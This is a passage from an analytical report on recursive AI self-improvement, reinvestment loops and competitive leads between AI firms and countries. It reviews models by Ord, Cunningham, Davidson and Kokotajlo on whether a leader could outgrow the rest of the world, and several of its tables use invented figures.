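| 4 | 16 times | year 8 | year 3.75 | year 4 |
| 5 | 32 times | year 10 | year 3.88 | year 4.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | year 20 | year 3.996 | year 7 |
| infinitely many | no limit | never | year 4 | never |

If every round takes two years, growth is exponential at 41% a year. If rounds get shorter but can't take less than six months, growth speeds up for three years and then settles at a fourfold increase every year.

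Rounds can shrink by less than half each time and still produce a singularity. If the first round took 2 years and each later one were 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many would fit into 20 years. But if they took 2 years, 1 year, two thirds of a year, half a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit. The gain per round matters little. Ord proves that even a loop that adds the same fixed amount each time reaches infinity if its rounds shrink fast enough, while no gain, however large, can make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

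This distinction is less sharp in practice than in mathematics. Even in the series that never reaches infinity, 82 rounds would finish within ten years, and computing power would have grown by a factor of nearly five trillion trillion. Physical limits would end either process long before computing power grew that much.

### What factories would have to do

For the halving case to hold, a chip factory in the fifth round would have to go from order to full production in about six weeks, and one in the tenth round in a day and a half. Faster computers shorten the time AI needs to design a building or plan deliveries, but they don't make concrete set faster. Every stage would have to speed up at the same rate, including making the factory's machines, because a round can't be shorter than any stage whose duration is fixed.

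Ord considers a minimum length for each round very likely in most loops that improve AI, and expects growth to pass through several phases. At first, people set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off as improvements run out.

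The shortest possible doubling time for physical industry is unknown. A calculation from tables of what each industry buys from the others, discussed in another podcast from Forethought, suggests that an economy with free labor could double about once a year. At that pace, money tied up in a factory for three years could have doubled three times elsewhere, so the factory would have to be worth eight times as much as its materials to justify the wait. Investors would therefore prefer cheap structures that go up quickly and don't last. It is unclear whether anyone could build advanced chip factories that way.

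Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an industry that doubles every week. They imagine AI directing human workers at first, followed by machines that copy themselves, and finally by manufacturing that places individual atoms. Weekly doubling would need production methods quite different from those in a TSMC factory.

### How much time a follower has

The length of a round affects how far a leader can pull ahead of a rival who runs the same loop six months later. With two-year rounds, the leader has twice the rival's computing power for six months, then the rival catches up and stays level until the leader's next round ends. If round lengths stop halving at six months, the leader's advantage settles at a factor of two. If they keep halving, the leader finishes the tenth round with 1,024 times the original computing power while the rival, still in the third round, has only 4 times.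 Ord warns that faster rounds of self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind in this way, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

A slow loop also weakens the effect of reinvesting more. In the earlier comparison, the actor reinvesting 70% had almost five times as much hardware after ten years as the one reinvesting 50%. If each round took three years longer, the ratio between them would rise only about 1.8-fold in a decade once growth had settled to a steady rate.

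A rival can use that time to copy methods, raise money or change policy. But building a chip industry may take longer than the rival has. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expected Terafab, the large chip complex Elon Musk has planned in Texas, to take five to ten years. A leader whose computing power doubled every two years would complete two to five doublings in that time. Slow construction most protects rivals who already have factories or can buy chips from someone who does.

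Developers can also improve their training methods several times while a single factory is under construction. If software progress can accelerate without new chips, which Davidson and colleagues consider about as likely as not, the leading side could gain an insurmountable advantage before either side opens its next factory.

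## One firm's revenue and compute: when a lead widens or closes

A leading AI firm can use both software research and reinvested revenue to stay ahead. In the September 2026 version of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues combine the software-research loop and the revenue loops in one condition for growth to accelerate. The condition applies to a single economy or firm and leaves out rivals, so a firm that meets it can still lose its lead if a rival's growth speeds up even more.

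### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop and then add the products. The table lists the links, with invented values in the last column.

| Link | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From software efficiency to AI capability | a | 0.5 |
| From computing power for training to AI capability | t | 0.5 |
| From training data to AI capability | u | 0.1 |
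| From AI capability to progress in software research | q | 1.1 |
| From computing power for research to progress in software research | e | 0.8 |
| From AI capability to revenue | y | 0.5 |

As in the innovation-network model, β measures how much harder research gets as software improves. It is 1 in this example. Acceleration sustains itself when

(a × q) ÷ β + y × (t + u) + (a × y × e) ÷ β > 1

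The core loop, (a × q) ÷ β, runs from better software to more capable AI and back to software research, and contributes 0.55. Spending revenue on training and data adds 0.30. Spending it on experiments and on running AI researchers improves the software, which adds another 0.20. No loop is strong enough alone, but together they total 1.05.

If y were 1.7, the loop from spending on training and data would have a strength of 1.02 on its own, and capability would accelerate even without any progress in software.

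Like the innovation-network model, the condition assumes a constant reinvestment share. A firm's extra revenue then buys proportionally more chips as long as its orders barely affect chip prices. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the best-funded developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. They can therefore grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, their growth will depend on how fast the world makes chips, and extra revenue will buy less.

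The value of y also depends on whose output it describes. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on how much AI capability raises world GDP. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. For an AI firm, y can include money from investors as well as customers, since better models attract both. One firm's progress could therefore speed up long before AI has much effect on GDP.

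Competition may lower y. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI developers and renewable energy, two developers first choose how capable to make their AI and then what to charge for it. Competition between them can make each one's revenue respond less to capability than a single developer's would. If y fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example above, the total would fall from 1.05 to 0.80.

Spending on running AI researchers may also bring quickly diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which an AI agent tried to make a small language model train faster. People working on the same problem needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one task. If the result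 holds more widely, extra revenue will help software research mainly by paying for experiments.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the core loop. Including the revenue loops, which they expect to be slower, would require five more elasticities, and there is little data on most of them.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one unit higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 units. They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which puts the returns to research at one. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each doubling of software efficiency must then at least double research productivity, which means a gain of at least about 15%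 per unit of the index.

They estimate that the actual gain is 9% per unit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9% per unit, compounded.

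On these figures, the core loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the revenue loops would have to contribute more than about 0.44 for the total to exceed one.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per unit. But even a correct average would not show any recent increase. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the newest models may add more per unit than the average.

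The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. It depends on how fast software improves, and published figures differ widely, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. If research effort triples each year, they imply these thresholds:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Returns to research | Threshold per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.00 | 15% |
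| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% estimate would already exceed the threshold. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean lower returns to research and a higher threshold.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on parallel research to the usual equation. If that limit rises slowly, automating research might raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely, even if returns are well above one.

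In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the link from AI capability to software research. The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers, so it is only weak evidence that the core loop is still below the threshold.

A firm could also pass the threshold without earning much more. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but not at the work customers pay for. Software research would then speed up while revenue and chip purchases lagged. This speedup could end quickly. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, training can never become more than twice as efficient.

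### Two firms with the same loop

The following example is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. Two AI firms spend the same share of their revenue on chips and pay the same price for them. Their hardware never wears out. The leader starts with 60% of their combined hardware and the follower with 40%, so the leader has 1.5 times as much.

With software unchanged, each firm's revenue grows with its own hardware to the power 0.8. More hardware also leads to better software, which adds 0.5 to the exponent. A fraction z of this software benefit spills over into a pool that both firms use equally, and the rest stays with the firm that developed it. The pool grows in proportion to the two firms' combined hardware. For each firm,

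yearly change in hardware = constant × (own hardware)^m × (pool)^(0.5z)

where

m = 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − z)

If both firms double their hardware, each firm's revenue rises about 2.5-fold (2^1.3), because the two exponents in the equation always add up to 1.3. Growth therefore accelerates whatever the value of z.

The relative size of the firms depends only on m, because the pool raises both firms' revenue by the same percentage. When m is above one, the larger firm grows faster in percentage terms and its lead widens. When m is below one, the smaller firm grows faster and the lead closes. The boundary is at z = 0.6. The table gives the leader's hardware as a multiple of the follower's:

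| Spillover z | m | Follower has doubled | Follower has grown 10-fold | Follower has grown 100-fold | Follower has grown 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.66 | 2.4 | 7.6 | about 3,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.11 |

The figure of 3,000 is so large because the leader is close to becoming infinite in the equation, which happens when the follower has grown about 1,370-fold. No real firm could keep growing as the equation describes up to that point.

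Without spillovers, the follower goes through the same growth as the leader, only later. If it starts out growing 50% a year, it reaches the leader's original size after about nine months. After five years, the follower has grown 100-fold and the leader has 7.6 times as much hardware as the follower, but the lag is still about nine months.

With z at 0.8, growth still accelerates, but the firms become more equal. Percentage growth can also slow while the lead widens. If customers spend a fixed $100 billion a year on AI, and the firms divide it in proportion to their hardware raised to the power 1.3, total hardware grows by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls. But the leader, with 1.5 times the hardware, earns about 1.7 times the revenue, so its lead widens just as in the top row of the table.

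### How much software spills over

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes several ways for know-how to reach firms with less computing power. Researchers gossip or change jobs, and rivals reconstruct methods from public information. Once one firm succeeds, others also know the problem can be solved and are more willing to work on it. Copying saves research money, which the follower can spend on chips.

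The largest spillover may come from the leader's own AI. Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. If a competitor can then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, it takes the lead without paying for the earlier steps. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself. It could also try to stop competitors from using the models it releases in this way, but Whitfill doubts there is a legal or technical way to do so.

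Spillovers also take time, which a constant z leaves out. A comment on the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks, spying and copying happen at an ordinary human pace, even if the leader's progress becomes a hundred times faster. Suppose copying takes a year. If the leader's software doubles in efficiency every year, the follower's is half as efficient as the leader's. If the leader's doubles every month, the follower's is 1/4,096 as efficient. AI could shorten the delay by helping with the copying, but a follower with weaker AI would get less help.

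A follower may also gain less than the leader from the same algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has made large training runs 2.5 times as efficient each year, but small ones only 1.5 times. Over three years, that is a 16-fold gain for large runs and 3.4-fold for small ones. So even if every method leaked, a firm with little computing power would not get the full benefit. This might change if chips became scarce, because researchers would then have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

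### Different reinvestment shares

When m is exactly 1, the ratio between the two firms stays at 1.5 as long as they reinvest the same share of revenue. If the leader reinvests 70% and the follower 50%, the leader's percentage growth rate is 1.4 times the follower's, so the leader has grown 25-fold by the time the follower has grown 10-fold. A follower that keeps reinvesting a larger share than the leader eventually overtakes it, however large the head start. If the follower reinvests 70% and the leader 50%, this happens once the leader has grown about 2.8-fold.

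Without spillovers, when m is 1.3, the head start matters more. If the leader reinvests 50%, the follower has to reinvest about 56% to keep the ratio from rising. If it reinvests more than that, it catches up and then pulls ahead.

Spillovers limit the lead a firm can gain by reinvesting more. With z at 0.8, a leader that reinvests 70% while the follower reinvests 50% eventually approaches a lead of about 29 to 1. With full spillover, the limit is about 5 to 1. So even if two firms share all their software, they don't become equal as long as one keeps reinvesting a larger share in hardware.

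### More expensive chips and outside money

For chips that become more expensive as demand rises, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the formula

chip price = base price × (1 + k × Q^η)

where Q is the world's orders, and k and η determine how steeply the price rises. If the price doubles, each firm in the example gets half as much hardware for its money, and both grow half as fast. The order of the firms doesn't change. The table above stays the same too, because its columns count how much the follower has grown, not how many years have passed.

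When hardware wears out, a price rise can leave the leader growing while the follower shrinks. Suppose that 30% of each firm's hardware wears out each year and there are no spillovers between the firms. The leader buys new hardware equal to 40% of its stock each year, and the follower buys about 35% of its own. If prices rise by 25%, these figures fall to 32% and about 28%. The leader then grows 2% a year, while the follower shrinks by almost 2%. But the follower could still overtake the leader if it had a long-term contract at the old price or more generous investors.

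Jafari and colleagues include investors in their equation for a firm's capital:

yearly change in capital = reinvested profit + outside finance − cost of that finance − depreciation − operating costs

Outside finance cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the firm's capital. For example, a firm with $100 million of capital might be able to raise $50 million a year, keeping $45 million after a 10% financing cost. If it loses $30 million of capital to depreciation, its capital grows 15% a year, ignoring operating costs and before it reinvests any profit. Reinvesting $20 million of profit raises growth to 35%. If profit grows less than proportionally with capital, growth gradually falls back toward 15%.

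Jafari and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that capital can grow at most exponentially. Their argument works if AI capability stays fixed, but the proof sketch leaves out capability gains that raise the profit from a given amount of capital. In the two-firm example, revenue also grows less than proportionally with hardware if software does not improve, but growth accelerates once it does.

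Both firms can borrow up to the same percentage of their capital, so the borrowing limit does not itself favor the larger one. In practice, investors may offer a market leader better terms. Jafari and colleagues model only one firm and leave interactions between firms to future work.

### Why a leader might invest more

In the two-firm example, the reinvestment shares are fixed. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) lets competing firms choose how much to invest in lower costs or better products. Cutting costs by $1 per unit saves $60 for a firm that sells 60 units, but only $40 for a rival that sells 40. The lower cost also attracts customers, which makes the larger firm's next improvement more valuable and the rival's less valuable.

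Athey and Schmutzler show that in many standard models of competition, the leader invests more, even if firms look only at immediate profits, because a lower unit cost is worth more to a firm that sells more. The same reasoning applies to AI software. An algorithm that halves the cost of answering a question is worth more to the firm that answers more questions.

But a leader can invest more than its follower and still see its lead shrink. In the two-firm example with z at 0.8, the leader starts with 1.5 times as much hardware as the follower but at first buys only 1.44 times as much, so the ratio between them falls. Athey and Schmutzler call higher investment by the leader "weak increasing dominance" and a growing market share "strong increasing dominance". They warn that fast depreciation can make market shares converge even if the leader always invests more.

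The leader's share can also fall if investment attracts new customers to the whole industry instead of taking them from rivals. Both conditions fit AI, since its hardware wears out quickly and its market is expanding.

A follower can also benefit if the leader runs out of easy improvements. If a completely new technology costs every firm the same, a follower gains more than the leader by adopting it, because the follower starts from a worse position. The leader's advantage is also less certain when there are more than two firms and they plan far ahead. Athey and Schmutzler note that lagging firms have taken the lead in semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft.

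The lead in AI has changed hands repeatedly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked unbeatable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook OpenAI's. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked among the top models again, and its coding product was quickly catching up with Anthropic's.

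Two identical firms that follow the equations above would never change places. But these changes at the top do not show that m is below one. Athey and Schmutzler also consider investments with uncertain results, where a follower can overtake the leader by luck and then has the stronger reason to invest. So even if a lead reinforces itself on average, a follower can still overtake the leader after one very successful product.

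### From more computing power to better AI

A growing lead in computing power does not always mean a growing lead in what AI can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a developer whose spending on training rises exponentially with one whose budget stays constant. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the gap in their computing power keeps growing. If a performance measure has an upper limit, such as 100% correct answers, both developers eventually get close to it and the performance gap disappears.

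On measures without an upper limit, the gap usually does not close. It closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. With logarithms to base 10, raising computing power from 10^10 to 10^100 increases this double logarithm only from 1 to 2.

A constant lead in computing power can look as if it is shrinking, depending on how AI performance is measured. On standard estimates, halving an AI's failure rate takes about 90 times as much computing power. Suppose the leader always has 8,100 times as much as the follower, enough to halve the rate twice. If the follower's AI fails on 4% of tasks, the leader's fails on 1%, a gap of three percentage points. After both increase their computing power 8,100-fold, the failure rates are 1% and 0.25%. The gap is then only 0.75 points, although the leader's AI still fails a quarter as often as the follower's.

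The revenue exponent, which was 0.8 in the two-firm example, depends partly on how customers value this difference. If 99% reliability is good enough for them, more computing power earns the leader little, and the exponent falls. If they want AI that works alone on ever longer tasks, they will keep paying for fewer errors. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* predicts that the most capable AI will be concentrated in a few firms in some fields and widely available in others.

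## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

A leading AI firm buys its chips, electricity and buildings from an economy many times its own size. To dominate that economy, the firm or its home country would have to produce more than the rest of the world combined. This would give it what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. Davidson's August 2025 essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether AI could bring about such a lead through economic growth alone, leaving war aside.

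### Growth in proportion to size

Davidson starts with countries that neither trade nor copy each other's technology. AI can do all cognitive and physical work, so each country can turn its output into more labor. Output follows

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then and k is a constant that all countries share. This curve is the solution to

yearly change in Y = kY²

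and dividing by Y gives a growth rate of kY. A country with twice the output therefore grows at twice the percentage rate.

Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and the follower with 40%. If the leader initially grows 30% a year, the follower grows 20%. After three years, the leader produces ten times as much as at the start and the follower two and a half times as much, so the leader's share has risen to 86%. Four months later, the leader's output reaches infinity, while the follower's is only three times its starting level.

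If all economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of world output stay the same. The United States produces about eight times as much as the United Kingdom, and if both grow 3% a year, that ratio will not change.

The equation assumes very strong returns. Its exponent p is 2, so an economy that doubles adds four times as much output each year. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for a fully automated economy suggest roughly 1.32. The table shows how much each side has to grow before a leader that starts with 60% produces 99% of the total:

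| Exponent p | Growth of the follower | Growth of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Davidson's equation) | 3-fold | about 200-fold |
| 1.5 | 24-fold | about 1,600-fold |
| 1.32 | about 320-fold | about 21,000-fold |
| 1 | never happens | never happens |

At the lower exponents, physical limits could interrupt growth before the leader has nearly all output. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that energy use could rise about a thousandfold. With p at 1.32, a leader that grew a thousandfold would have 93% of output, and the follower would still have 7%.

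Davidson also makes the argument without the equation. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country with 50% more output than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower. Davidson thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

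A country with a larger economy isn't necessarily more technologically advanced. The United States produces more than the United Kingdom mostly because it has about five times as many people, and the two use much the same technology. A larger economy gains a technological lead only if it also makes faster technical progress and keeps the results to itself.

### Why the leader needs more than half

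Countries that trade can use machines and materials they didn't make, so their growth depends on the output of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc can outgrow the rest only if it produces more than half of world output.

Davidson doubts that the United States could outgrow the rest of the world by striking clever deals with one country at a time. Its share of world output would shrink toward zero if it didn't trade, which puts it in a weak bargaining position, and a century of trade hasn't given it a majority.

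The United States and its allies already have a narrow majority. Davidson's rounded figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so the group would lose its majority if either Canada or Australia left.

A bloc with such a thin majority would also take a long time to pull far ahead. In Davidson's equation, the rest of the world would grow 50-fold before the bloc produced 99% of world output. With p at 1.32, the rest of the world would have to grow about 3 million-fold first.

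### An eightfold gain like Britain's

A single country might pass 50% of world output by automating its economy before the others. Davidson cites Britain as a precedent, since its share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the United States would produce a little above 70% of world output. China, starting from a quarter of the rest of the world's output, would reach two thirds of the total with the same gain.

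Davidson multiplies the ratio because a 25% share can't rise eightfold. The method also fits Britain's figures, since its ratio went from 1:99 to 8:92, a gain of slightly more than eightfold. Britain's rise shows that a small country can grow much faster than the rest of the world for a long time, but it is poor evidence that AI could take a country from a quarter of the world economy to nearly three quarters. The period begins more than 250 years before steam-powered factories, so some of the gain had nothing to do with an industrial lead. And after more than a century of industrial leadership, Britain still produced only 8% of the world's output.

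The United States wouldn't need a gain that large, since tripling its output relative to everyone else's would bring it to 50% of world output. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year with existing technology. At that rate, a two-year head start would quadruple US output relative to everyone else's, raising its share from 25% to 57%.

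That factor applies only once the automated economy is running at full speed. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because the world has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. If the first doubling takes four years, a two-year head start at that stage gives the leader a factor of only 1.4, or 32% of world output. The lead later grows to a factor of four if the followers stay two years behind.

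Unlike in Davidson's equation, the advantage from this kind of head start is limited, because the ratio between the two sides stops changing once both double every year. To go from 25% to 99% this way, the United States would need to be about eight years ahead.

### The cost of cutting off trade

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips.

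Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss from ending trade. Suppose that ending trade cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would regain its earlier output in about 19 months. The leader might not have to end trade at all, because threatening to do so could win it a trade deal that preserved its lead. Or it could reduce its dependence on trade gradually, which Davidson considers especially plausible.

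This reply works only if both sides lose about the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its former output and the others fell only to half of theirs, the two sides would produce equal amounts. The United States could easily lose more than the others, since TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. A bloc that included both places would lose much less.

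### Copying

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can adopt inventions without doing the work of developing them, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States in the 20th century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of performance against the computing power used at inference, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy, or take a robot apart to see how it works. In the two-firm example, large enough spillovers closed the gap between the firms even as growth accelerated.

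A government that wanted to stop this would have to act against its own companies' interests. When an American firm sells an advanced machine to a German one, both gain. But other German firms learn something about how to build such machines, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to care about that. Each sale makes the United States richer while reducing its share of future world output. To protect that share, the government would have to ban many profitable exports, or charge foreigners enough to make up for the lost lead. Banning exports would also weaken the reinvestment loop at home, because export income helps pay for hardware.

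Production would probably spread too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies may profit most by having their AI direct workers abroad, for example as they build robots in a German factory. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the gains, while a single AI company could charge monopoly prices. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could use their profits to buy the foreign factories.

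Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by extending today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it.

### How fast a follower could copy

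Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks Davidson overrates diffusion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagined technology advancing 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, a lead of four months to three years could matter as much as a 30-year lead did before. Leaks and spying would speed up much less, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project can keep secrets better than an entire economy.

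In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart move farther apart as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Public research is like a wind that pushes both cars, and if most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the gap in seconds shrinks.

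Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else knows, giving it a one-year lead. The world then speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, while the leader's secret discoveries increase only to 200. The leader has twice as many secret discoveries as before, but others could match them in about ten weeks.

The correction also affects Davidson's 14-year lead, which stays constant only if each country makes all of its own progress. The larger the share of progress that comes from shared knowledge, the faster the lead shrinks. Kokotajlo still thought a company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research when takeoff began.

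Kokotajlo also commented under Davidson's essay that copying would keep its ordinary human pace, so an American product would be obsolete by the time German engineers without comparable AI had reproduced it. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, because a copier has the finished product to learn from.

Davidson assumed that German firms could buy good AI from American or Chinese companies, while Kokotajlo assumed that the leader was months ahead and kept its best systems for itself. Davidson then accepted that others might be unable to copy the leader's AI if they were six months behind while AI software was improving explosively. But he expected them to get AI of about the same quality once software progress slowed, and thought they could still catch up if industry took many more years to expand. Kokotajlo thought that by then the leader would already own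 more than half of the capital that mattered.

The disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo depends on how much industry can grow while one side has better AI. If industry doubles every year, as Binder estimates, a six-month lead increases output by a factor of only 1.4, which favors Davidson's view. Kokotajlo's view requires much faster doubling. Binder's estimate can't rule that out, because it assumes no new technology.

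### Partners who might be next

Davidson's last objection is that some members of the winning bloc could be outgrown in turn. If 100 people each control 1% of the world economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer a world in which no group ever outgrows the rest.

Davidson suggests that a bloc might go ahead anyway because its members accept the risk or use AI to make binding promises to each other. He finds two other reasons more compelling. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

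The second of these doesn't help an alliance, which has no common government. On Davidson's figures, the United States makes up almost exactly half of the American-led bloc, so its allies would have good reason to worry that it would outgrow them next. They could insist on access to the technology, which would make them harder to outgrow later.

### Keeping the lead

Even a country that outgrew the world might not stay ahead. When it reached the limits of technology, its growth would stop while other countries kept catching up. Davidson thinks it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the energy in space, and it would then keep that share even after everyone else had the same technology.

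Economic dominance also doesn't guarantee control over other countries. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this point in an exchange that Davidson posted under the essay. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that the essay should have addressed this. He expects that such a large economic lead would eventually produce technology that could disable an opponent's nuclear forces, but calls this more speculative.

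### One company against the rest

Kokotajlo's *Review* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found it plausible that a major power, but not a company, could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Davidson's essay discusses the company case at the end.

The company first needs a temporary monopoly on the most capable AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, and use its better software to attract investors and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favorable regulation or sabotage its rivals. In Davidson's scenario, the monopoly lasts months or perhaps years. During that time the company controls nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, because AI does far more of it than people do.

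Producing goods takes physical capital as well as thinking, so the company also has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival catches up. Davidson puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly world output. If it spent $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, the company would need 400 years to buy that much, so it needs machines that build more machines.

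Davidson generously gives it $1 trillion of such machines and a further nine months of monopoly. If the stock doubles every month,

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. The table varies the doubling time and keeps the rest of the world at $400 trillion:

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time needed to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
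| 2 months | $23 trillion | 1.4 years |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The company ends up with about 5% of the world's capital if the doubling time is two months, but less than half a percent if it is a year.

The $400 trillion figure matters much less than the doubling time. Much of the world's capital can't be used to make machines. If only a tenth of it could, the company would have to reach $40 trillion, but would still need to double its stock about every seven weeks.

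Present estimates are nowhere near that. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots would at first take around a year to double in number, given abundant AI labor and current physical technology. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year.

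A monopoly on AI does little to shorten these times. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock. The number of robots would take longer to double, because building more of them requires the steel, electricity and machine tool industries to expand too. *The AI industrial explosion*, the technical version of Binder's estimate, finds that the economy would grow only slightly faster if robots and computing cost nothing.

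The company would also depend on other firms. Davidson points out in the comments that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with a rival instead. Kokotajlo replies that a company with superhuman AI could buy ASML or lure away its suppliers. Governments could also step in, and would have strong national security reasons to do so. One advantage a company has over a country is that it can refuse any sale that would help others copy its technology.

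Davidson concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't. In a later edit to the essay, he raised his estimate of the odds. He had originally measured growth from the point when AI first matched people at cognitive work, but he now thinks the calculation should start after the burst of software progress that follows. By then the company would have much more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots, so very short doubling times are easier to imagine.

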